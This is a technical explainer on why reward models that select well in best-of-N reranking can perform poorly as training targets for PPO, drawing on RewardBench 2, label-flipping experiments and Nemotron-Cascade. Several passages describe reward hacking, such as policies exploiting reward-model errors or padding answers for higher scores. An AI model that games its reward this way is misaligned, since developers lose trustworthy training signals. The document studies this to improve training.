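# Reward models that are good rerankers but poor optimization targets

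## Reward models and the two ways of using them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to track how good the answer is. People who build language models use reward models for selection and for training. In selection, the language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. In training, an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Even when a reward model reliably picks the best of several answers, a language model trained against the reward model's scores can barely improve or get worse.

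Both uses developed within reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes three stages. First, a pretrained language model learns to imitate answers written by people. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model against the reward model. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a *policy*, a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, and the *base policy* is the language model before any optimization against the reward model.

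### Learning a score from comparisons

People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, which is why the training data consist of pairs. The reward model is usually a converted language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small linear layer that turns the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B) into one score.

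The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing, over all pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss

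$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 1.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point below the rejected one, 0.31 if it scores 1 point above, and 0.05 if it scores 3 points above. Training therefore acts mostly on pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order or scores nearly equally, since widening an already large lead reduces the loss very little.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a textbook that shares its title with the survey). The two answers in a pair always share a prompt, so the constant could even differ from prompt to prompt. The comparisons therefore don't determine whether an answer that scores 0.7 on a cooking question is better than one that scores 0.6 on a physics question.

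The labels also usually record only which answer won, not by how much. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to use the size of the preference by adding a margin term to the loss, which required a larger gap between the two answers' scores when annotators had seen a larger difference. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing diminishing improvements from it.

### Pairwise accuracy

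Reward models are usually tested on pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs they put in the correct order; random guessing would get 50% right. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that, for a prompt $x$ and a pair of answers $y$ and $y'$ drawn from some distribution, $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$ has the same sign as the true difference in quality.

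Some benchmarks are stricter. In *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model passes only if it gives the right answer the top score, so guessing earns 25%. The best model in the paper's results averaged 84.1 across six domains but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

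A reward model's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing whose answers it was tested on. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models, varying the share of training pairs that came from the base policy's own answers. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The model trained only on the base policy's answers correctly ordered 66.0% of fresh pairs from that policy and 63.0% of the UltraFeedback pairs. The model trained only on UltraFeedback correctly ordered 58.7% and 76.2%, respectively. The second model looks far better on a benchmark of outside answers, but it is worse at judging the base policy's answers, which are the ones reinforcement learning would start from.

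Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. This spread, which Razin and colleagues call reward variance, matters a good deal for training but doesn't affect which response a reranker picks.

### Three procedures

Take one prompt and four sampled answers, to which the reward model gives 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. (The numbers come from an example by Lambert.)

Best-of-N, or reranking, happens when the system answers a prompt. The policy samples N answers, the reward model scores each finished answer, and the system returns the one with the highest score. In this example, it returns the first answer and discards the other three. Scores of 70, 30, 50 and 20 would have led to the same choice, because the first answer would still have scored highest. Reranking doesn't change the policy's weights.

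Rejection sampling fine-tuning does the sampling and scoring ahead of time, over a whole set of training prompts:

1. The base policy writes N answers to each prompt.
2. The reward model scores all of them.
3. The developer keeps the best and discards the rest.
4. The policy trains on the kept answers by imitation, with the same loss as in ordinary fine-tuning on human-written text.

The policy's weights change only after scoring is finished, so the reward model scores only the starting policy's outputs unless the developer runs another round.

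"The best" in step 3 can mean the top answer for each prompt or the top answers overall. In Lambert's full example, with five prompts, taking the five highest scores overall selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, where the best score was 0.6. Selecting this way compares scores across prompts, but the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine how those scores compare. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-N, without fine-tuning.

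Policy gradient methods alternate between scoring and training:

1. The current policy samples answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. An update raises the probability of answers that scored above average and lowers that of the rest.
4. The changed policy samples the next batch.

The four scores average 0.425, so in the simplest version, which uses that average as the baseline, the first answer gets a push of +0.275, the second −0.125, the third +0.075 and the fourth −0.225. The size of every score affects the update. The common algorithms differ in how they set the baseline. RLOO compares each answer with the mean of the others, while PPO trains a second network to predict the expected score and also limits how far one update can move the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook, gives the length of such a run as "often thousands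 or millions of batches".

From the second batch onward, the reward model scores answers from a policy that its own earlier scores have shaped. For this reason, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) treats the two uses differently, though it uses one kind of learned scorer for both: a discriminator, which is a network that learns to tell the policy's answers from human demonstrations. The discriminator ranks the candidates for best-of-N. For policy gradient, the researchers keep refitting it on recent answers, because a discriminator fitted only to the initial policy can go on rewarding cues that no longer separate the policy's answers from the demonstrations.

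### The penalty for moving away from the base policy

Maximizing the score alone invites trouble when the score is imperfect, so RLHF commonly subtracts a penalty for distance from the base policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})\big].$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a given prompt is

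$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An answer's density ratio is the fraction inside the logarithm, which is the answer's new probability divided by its old one.

Suppose only two answers are possible, A and B, and the base policy gives each 50% of the time. A trained policy that gives A 90% of the time and B 10% has a divergence of 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. A policy identical to the base has a divergence of zero. If a policy always gives an answer that the base policy gave once in a million times, its divergence is 13.8 nats.

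The same toy case shows what $\beta$ does. Liu and colleagues give the objective's exact solution, which multiplies each answer's base probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the policy answers A 88% of the time at a $\beta$ of 0.5 and over 99.99% of the time at a $\beta$ of 0.1. With a weak penalty, a modest lead in the score removes B almost entirely, whether or not A is the better answer.

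### Scores, not slopes

A common misunderstanding is that reinforcement learning on text differentiates through the reward model, following its slope towards whatever it scores most highly. It does not. Leaving the penalty aside, the policy gradient, as set out in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024), is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big],$$

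where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. The derivative falls on the policy's log-probability and nowhere else. The reward is a plain multiplier, and a grade from a person or the output of a checking program would fit into the same slot. Text is a string of discrete symbols, so there is in any case no smooth path from the score back through the sampled words to the weights. One consequence is that the policy cannot read the reward model's mistakes off its internals. It has to produce a bad answer with a high score before an update can make that answer more common.

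Image generators are different because their sampling process is differentiable. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, 2023) sent the scorer's gradient back through the sampling steps and maximized an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement learning baseline, though the generator eventually collapsed into producing very similar high-scoring images. At scale, the method's main problems are memory use and gradients that grow uncontrollably over many steps, which Wang, Niu and colleagues (*Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, 2026) try to limit.

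### True reward and its stand-ins

Whether a policy has improved depends on the true reward, the quality that the reward model should track. For a chat assistant, this is roughly what people prefer, so measuring it requires human labels, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure true reward throughout many training runs, and estimating a preference accurately takes many labels when the differences are small.

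So the researchers replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, and defined its score as the true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the remaining 10% as a test set. They then optimized against a proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

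*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture, and that making the gold model much larger than the proxy imitates this shortfall. Using a gold model also allows comparisons that would not be possible with human judges. Razin and colleagues used a public reward model called ArmoRM as their gold standard, so they could train one policy directly on the true reward and compare it with policies trained on proxies.

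Using model judges makes the experiments somewhat less realistic, because models are more consistent than people, whose preferences vary. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in its own experiments. Gao and colleagues used labels with no randomness, after trying randomly drawn labels and getting noisier results. A proxy trained on the same number of human labels would probably be worse.

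Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. Their gold model and proxies all used the GPT-3 architecture. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate long answers, for example, the policy can write longer answers without lowering its gold score. Both problems suggest that such experiments understate the damage from optimizing against a proxy, although the direction of this error is a guess.

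The main limitation, by their own account, is that experiments of this kind cannot detect when a policy learns to give answers that only appear to be what people wanted. People sometimes choose such answers, but the experiments treat the gold model's verdict as true by definition.

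## The same reward models tested by selection and by training

One way to check whether selection and training favor different reward models is to use the same set of reward models for both and compare the rankings. The training half takes a lot of compute, because every reward model needs its own reinforcement learning runs. The largest such comparison, by Malik and colleagues, tested 113 reward models by selection and only 17 by training. They wanted to find out whether scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict how useful a reward model will be.

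### RewardBench 2: selection

A single policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote all the candidate answers. It is an open model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example answers but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, which cover mathematics, programming, factual recall, reasoning, following exact instructions and open-ended chat. Each reward model ranked the 16 answers, and the researchers graded its top choice as the policy's only answer.

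Across the 113 reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average best-of-16 result. Scores on the benchmark's factuality questions tracked the best-of-16 results most closely. Scores on its mathematics questions were especially useful for predicting results on the mathematics and programming tests.

The researchers chose favorable conditions, and the 0.87 applies to a policy whose answers vary a good deal in quality. They also tried stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but too many of the 16 answers were already correct, which left the reward models little to get wrong. With those policies, the seven tests no longer agreed about which reward models were better.

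### RewardBench 2: training

To test the reward models in training, Malik and colleagues started PPO from the same Tulu policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. For comparison, a version of Tulu trained directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3.

The 17 reward models fall into three groups. Nine came from the Tulu family and had trained on preference data whose prompts resembled those used in PPO. Three more came from the same family, but the researchers had deliberately spoiled them by flipping preference labels. The remaining five either started from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or had trained only on Skywork, a preference dataset with other prompts. Eight of the 17 are enough to show the pattern:

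| Reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Policy average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
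| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, three passes at a higher learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The last two columns average different tasks, seven for selection and nine for training, so only the rankings of the reward models can be compared between them. The difference between 56.4 and 54.5 is not evidence that selection beat training by two points.

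That order changes drastically when the reward models are used for training. The policy trained with the best selector of the 17, which scored 56.4, gained 0.4 points over its starting level. The policy trained with a reward model that scored 48.0 on selection, third from the bottom, gained 6.1 points.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). Across the published scores of the 17 reward models, it is 0.79 between the benchmark and best-of-16, −0.04 between the benchmark and PPO, and 0.14 between best-of-16 and PPO.

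### Lineage and prompts

Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between the reward model and the PPO setup. They say a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy and be trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO. The first five rows of the table allow a fairly clean check of this explanation, because those reward models share a learning rate and were each trained for one epoch.

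Starting from Llama instead of Tulu made the reward models better at selection but worse for PPO training. Among the models trained on both datasets, the best-of-16 average rose from 53.8 to 56.4 and the PPO result fell from 60.4 to 54.5. Among those trained on Tulu data alone, the best-of-16 average rose from 53.0 to 54.7 and the PPO result fell from 60.3 to 56.4.

Changing the prompts, by replacing the Tulu data with Skywork, lowered both the PPO result, from 60.3 to 58.5, and the best-of-16 average, from 53.0 to 49.2. The benchmark overrated the Skywork reward model for both uses, so its error is little evidence of any difference between selecting and training.

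The reversal therefore depends mainly on the three reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Without them, the rank correlation between best-of-16 and PPO rises from 0.14 to 0.63.

Those three are still closely related to the policy. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ in their later training. They also share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into units. For practical reasons, all 17 reward models had to use the same tokenizer as the policy.

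Reward models slightly favor answers from their own base model, which may partly explain why a reward model built on a closely related model works so poorly for training. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on a given base model ranked that model's answers higher than other reward models did. A Llama-based reward model might therefore reward Tulu for answering more like Llama.

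In the selection test, the Llama-based reward models chose among Tulu's answers better than any of the other 14 reward models, so the gap in training can't simply come from their misjudging Tulu's answers. The problem must lie in the size of the scores, the prompts used for training, or the answers that appear only once the policy has begun to change. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. The researchers repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the base policy (a $\beta$ of 0.0325 instead of 0.05), and the gap remained.

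They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own policy and prompts. Downloading the model itself is reasonable for best-of-N but risky for PPO.

### Saturation, and the limits of 17 runs

Among the nine matched reward models, quality made little difference to how well the trained policy performed. The reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, close to the 60.3 of the version trained without a reward model. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score, and the rank correlation between selection and training results within this group is zero.

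This could mean that any decent matched reward model is good enough, or that the policy had reached the limit of what this preference data and these nine tasks allow, so a better reward model could not raise its scores further. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models with different accuracies also performed about equally well in PPO. Accuracy does matter at the bottom of the scale. Training with the reward model that scored 6.1 on the benchmark, far below the 25 expected from guessing, lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0.

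The 17 runs leave a good deal unsettled because they involve one starting policy and one algorithm, and the evidence on lineage comes from a single alternative starting model. A gap of five or six points is hard to dismiss, but differences of half a point among the matched reward models could easily be noise.

Each PPO score comes from the best intermediate checkpoint of the policy across a variety of settings. If a policy improved and then deteriorated by exploiting its reward model, the score reflects only the improvement. The experiment therefore shows how good a policy each reward model could produce, but not how safely one could keep training against it.

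Switching to another benchmark wouldn't have helped. The three Llama-based reward models again ranked in the top three on the original RewardBench, with scores between 88.6 and 89.3. This is weaker confirmation than it looks because the benchmarks are nearly the same test, correlating with one another at 0.89 to 0.98 on these 17 reward models.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

The 17 reward models differed in several ways at once. For *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models that differed only in the share of preference labels flipped at random. All ten were trained from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same collection of preference pairs. Each served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as its proxies, which gives 90 combinations.

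For every combination, the researchers measured accuracy on the RewardBench data and then optimized Llama 3 8B Instruct against the proxy, once by best-of-N and once by PPO. They expressed the result as a fraction of what the gold model itself would have achieved:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimizing against the proxy and the gold model with identical settings. NDR stands for normalized drop ratio. If optimizing against the gold model raises the gold score from 1 to 3, and optimizing against the proxy raises it from 1 to 2, the ratio is 0.5. A negative ratio means optimizing against the proxy lowered the gold score.

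Accuracy correlated more strongly with this ratio for best-of-N (Spearman correlation of 0.753) than for PPO (0.610). The other correlation measures also show this gap. For PPO in particular, reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies. Wen and colleagues think best-of-N is more predictable because it is "a more localized and stable optimization algorithm".

The experiment used strong forms of both methods. In best-of-N, each reward model chose among 1,280 answers per prompt, and in PPO, the researchers set the penalty for moving away from the base policy to zero. When they varied the penalty in a follow-up, the correlation for PPO was 0.669 at a coefficient of 0.05 and 0.627 at 0.10. A moderate penalty closes much of the gap with best-of-N, which supports the idea that the optimizer's freedom makes accuracy less informative.

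The follow-up also shows how uncertain these correlations are. With the same reward models and the penalty at zero, as in the main experiment, the correlation was 0.484 instead of 0.610. These two estimates of what should be the same quantity differ by 0.126, almost as much as the 0.143 gap between best-of-N and PPO. The 90 combinations reuse only ten reward models, so they provide much less information than 90 independent experiments would. The direction of the gap between best-of-N and PPO fits the RewardBench 2 results, but its size is uncertain.

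### Which answers a test should contain

Wen and colleagues also asked which test pairs best predict performance in each use. They ranked many answers to each prompt by gold score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-N, accuracy was most predictive on pairs of a middle-ranked answer and a lower-ranked one. For PPO, it was most predictive on pairs of a high-ranked answer and a middle-ranked one.

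Their explanation is that PPO pushes the policy further, so its answers come to rank higher and the reward model has to distinguish good answers from very good ones. A reward model could be reliable at rejecting bad answers but poor at this finer distinction. An ordinary accuracy score would hide this weakness because it counts every pair equally.

Accuracy on mathematics questions predicted results on mathematics questions at 0.610 in best-of-N, but at 0.145 in PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from interference between prompts. When a policy trains on all kinds of prompts together, an update from a chat question can change how it does mathematics, whereas a reranker's choice on one prompt doesn't affect its choices on others. They did not test this explanation separately.

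Testing on the policy's own answers raised the correlation for PPO from 0.610 to 0.648 but lowered it for best-of-N from 0.753 to 0.644.

### What random label noise leaves out

Random noise is convenient because one can work out what it should do. Suppose that a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow a normal distribution, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. Then among answers with a given proxy score above the average, the share of that advantage that is real is

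$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, the proxy orders 75% of pairs correctly and half of the apparent gain is real. About nine tenths of the gain is real at 90% accuracy, and only about one tenth at 60%. A developer could then predict the expected loss from accuracy alone. Further optimization would also never lower the true reward, because a higher proxy score would always mean a higher true reward on average, though the true reward would rise by less than the proxy score.

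The best-of-N results didn't fit this model. When Wen and colleagues used the reward model trained on clean labels as the gold standard, the gold score barely fell as selection grew stronger. When they used the one trained with 15% of labels flipped, the gold score fell noticeably for nearly every proxy. Proxies of similar accuracy behaved differently in the two cases, so their errors can't all have been independent noise.

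Real reward models probably have worse errors than models trained on randomly flipped labels. Random flips don't favor any particular kind of answer, but human annotators make systematic mistakes, such as preferring the longer or more confident of two answers. A reward model can learn such a preference, and a policy can then exploit it.

Random flips also compress the scores. With 20% of the labels flipped, even a preference that everybody shares is labeled correctly only 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the better answer leads by about 1.4 points, however obvious the preference is. Compression doesn't change which answer a reranker picks, but it can slow policy training, as Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance implies.

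Wen and colleagues also tested two other sources of error. They trained some reward models from Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and others on different amounts of data. Accuracy was a much weaker predictor of results when the amount of data varied than when model size varied. They ran these checks only with best-of-N, so it remains open whether the gap between selection and PPO is the same for realistic errors.

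### Similar as selectors, different as trainers

One experiment comes closer to the situation a developer would face, with several plausible reward models that select about equally well. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward model meant to better represent disagreement among annotators and compares it with three existing kinds.

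The plain version uses the Bradley-Terry loss with soft labels: if 70% of annotators preferred an answer, the label is 0.7. A second version, which the researchers call BT(Hard), replaces each such fraction with the majority's choice. The Gaussian version gives every answer both an average score $r$ and a spread $s$ that represents uncertainty. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is then

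$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The Gaussian version is flawed because comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the scores. With scores of 2 and 1 and a spread of 1 for each, the probability is 76%, and it is still 76% with scores of 20 and 10 and a spread of 10 for each. Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two coarse "anchor" labels per answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. An existing reward model or a language model acting as judge supplies these labels.

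For the downstream test, the researchers trained all the reward models on MultiPref, a preference dataset with several annotators per pair. They used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct as the policy and UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, as the gold standard. They plotted the average gold score on 500 held-out prompts separately against the number of best-of-N candidates (from 1 to 64) and against PPO training progress.

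In the best-of-N plot, the curves of the three existing versions lie close together, below those of the anchored models. In the PPO plot, the three existing versions diverge. BT(Hard) and the Gaussian version deteriorate quickly, while the anchored models stay stable and strong throughout. Comparing the three existing versions by best-of-64 would have given almost no warning of how differently they behave under PPO.

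Two benchmarks ranked the three versions by accuracy in opposite orders, so the version chosen on accuracy would have depended on the benchmark. On RewardBench, the plain version scored lowest at 71.7%, the Gaussian version scored 73.2%, and BT(Hard) scored highest at 75.9%. On the second benchmark, built from human preferences, the plain version scored highest at 59.3% and BT(Hard) scored lowest at 57.1%.

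Fang and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, but the scale of the scores may also have contributed. They measured wider gaps between scores in BT(Hard) than in the plain version, and nothing in the preference data fixes the Gaussian version's scale. They used the same penalty coefficient, 0.02, in all PPO runs. Doubling every score has the same effect on the objective as halving the penalty, so a reward model with larger scores lets the policy move further from its starting point. If this was part of the cause, retuning the penalty for each reward model would shrink the difference.

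Selection can also reveal a reward model's weakness before any training, if N is large enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a best-of-N test on 1,000 prompts with up to 405 candidates. Among three reward models, the standard Bradley-Terry one gave its chosen answers the highest scores, but the gold model rated those answers lowest.

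### Reward model size in Nemotron-Cascade

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* project offers evidence from a full-scale training effort, although it compares reward models only by training. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, trained reward models from four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct and used each for reinforcement learning on the same 7-billion-parameter policy. RewardBench accuracy rose with size:

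| Reward model size (parameters) | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 91.98% |
| 14 billion | 93.22% |
| 32 billion | 93.56% |
| 72 billion | 95.15% |

The full range is just over three points, but the policies differed considerably. The researchers tested them on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts graded by a language model, both with and without a correction for style. The 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the best result with the correction. The score of the policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter model depended heavily on whether the correction was applied, because the policy was raising its reward by writing longer answers, as seen in the training records. Answer length stayed much more stable with the largest reward model.

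The damage also appeared outside chat. A policy trained with the largest reward model scored about 3% higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, than one trained with the smallest. On programming tests, the choice of reward model changed scores by less than 1%.

All four runs used the recipe developed for the largest reward model, with no penalty for moving away from the base policy. Wang and colleagues report that smaller reward models give noisier scores and need such a penalty, along with rescaled rewards, to keep training stable. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how badly the small reward models would do with a recipe suited to them.

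The team's experience with benchmarks matches the RewardBench 2 results. Reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poorly aligned policies, but the highest-scoring model did not necessarily give the best policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that RewardBench is nearly saturated above 90%, and that a reward model's particular weaknesses matter more above that score.

The NVIDIA team's results support what Malik and colleagues found about prompts but fit less well with their account of lineage. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made reinforcement learning unstable or caused it to collapse, so the team drew its prompts from the reward model's dataset. The final Nemotron-Cascade policies started from Qwen 3 base models and their reward model from Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, yet training still improved scores on nearly every benchmark. Either a large reward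 model can make up for a difference in lineage, or the trouble with Llama and Tulu had a more specific cause.

### Benchmarks that predict training better

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with a more encouraging record, tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. It pairs answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. The chosen answer in each pair follows criteria specific to the user, and the rejected one deliberately ignores them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for accuracy and relevance, but on the personal criteria the chosen answers averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The best reward model scored 75.94% in its strongest domain.

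Ma and colleagues then used reward models for best-of-N and PPO, and found that their benchmark predicted the results of both better than earlier personalization benchmarks did. This seems to contradict the RewardBench 2 experiment, where accuracy barely predicted PPO results.

The two designs differ, though, in how closely the benchmark resembles the eventual goal, and a closer resemblance should improve prediction. The personalization study graded the resulting policies by the same kind of user-specific criteria that separate good answers from bad ones in its benchmark. RewardBench 2 deliberately used new prompts and compared its scores with general tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming. The finding is also relative, since a benchmark can beat earlier ones without a strong correlation.

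Another possibility is to keep the pairs but count the mistakes differently. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that ordinary accuracy wrongly treats all ranking errors as equally harmful. In a simplified model of policy gradient training, the push on an answer is its current probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the policy's average, so an error on an answer that the policy almost never writes has almost no effect.

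Some reward model errors even help training. A policy might give a mediocre answer 60% of the time, a poor one 39% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1. The average reward is 0.31. Training on the true reward pushes the mediocre answer up with a strength of 0.6 × 0.19, or 0.114, and the excellent one with only 0.01 × 0.69, or about 0.007. The policy therefore moves toward the mediocre answer first and may stay there for a long time. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, training pushes up only the excellent answer, and the policy may learn faster.

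Shang and colleagues used this reasoning to build versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by how much it should harm a given starting policy. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the weighted versions usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. Because the weights depend on the starting policy, the same reward model can get different scores for different starting policies.

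## Why best-of-N tolerates an imperfect reward model

For best-of-N, a reward model only has to give its highest score to a good candidate. The winning margin and the order of the other candidates don't matter. Best-of-N also returns only answers sampled from the base policy, which limits how often a bad answer with a high score can win. Such answers can win more often as N grows, and with enough candidates, best-of-N can do worse than returning a single random sample.

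### Only the order of the scores matters

Let $g$ be any strictly increasing function. If $r(x,y_1) > r(x,y_2)$, then $g(r(x,y_1)) > g(r(x,y_2))$, so the same candidate has the highest score before and after applying $g$. Doubling every score, or squeezing all the scores into the range from 0.500 to 0.501 without changing their order, leaves the choice unchanged. The function can differ from prompt to prompt, because best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. The arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves in each prompt's scores therefore doesn't affect which answer is chosen.

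Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that orders every pair of answers correctly is the best possible one for best-of-N. Such a model ranks any N candidates in the same order as the true reward, so it picks the one with the highest true reward. No other reward model can pick a better answer from the same candidates, so none can do better on average. Policy gradient has no such guarantee, because it also depends on the spread of the scores.

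Real reward models misrank many pairs of answers. How much this harms best-of-N depends on how often it returns answers that the reward model misjudges.

### No answer becomes more than N times as likely

Suppose the base policy gives answer $y$ with probability $p$. Best-of-N can return $y$ only if at least one of the N samples is $y$. Each sample is $y$ with probability $p$, so the chance that at least one of them is $y$ is at most $Np$. Therefore

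$$\pi_N(y \mid x) \;\le\; N\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_N$ is the distribution of the answers that best-of-N returns. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove this limit on the density ratio and build their analysis of best-of-N on it.

Best-of-N returns an answer at most N times as often as the base policy produces it, however bad the reward model is. If the base policy gives some disastrous answer once in a million times, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million, even if the reward model scores it above everything else. Reinforcement learning has no comparable fixed limit.

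An exact formula comes from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a sampled answer scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, then

$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

An answer with a base probability of 1% and the top score has $F = 1$ and $F^- = 0.99$. Best-of-16 returns it 14.9% of the time, close to the upper bound of 16%. An equally common answer in the middle of the ranking is almost never returned.

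The formula also shows how far best-of-N moves from the base policy overall. Let $u$ be an answer's percentile in the ranking, from 0 to 1. If every individual answer is rare, the best of N candidates falls below percentile $u$ with probability $u^N$, which makes the density ratio at that percentile $N u^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers. The average of $\log u$ over those answers is $-1/N$, so

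$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) \approx \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Beirami and colleagues show that this expression, which researchers had often treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. It is nearly exact when N is small and answers are long and varied, because the policy is then unlikely to write the same answer twice. It can be far too high when there are few possible answers. If the base policy chooses between two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is.

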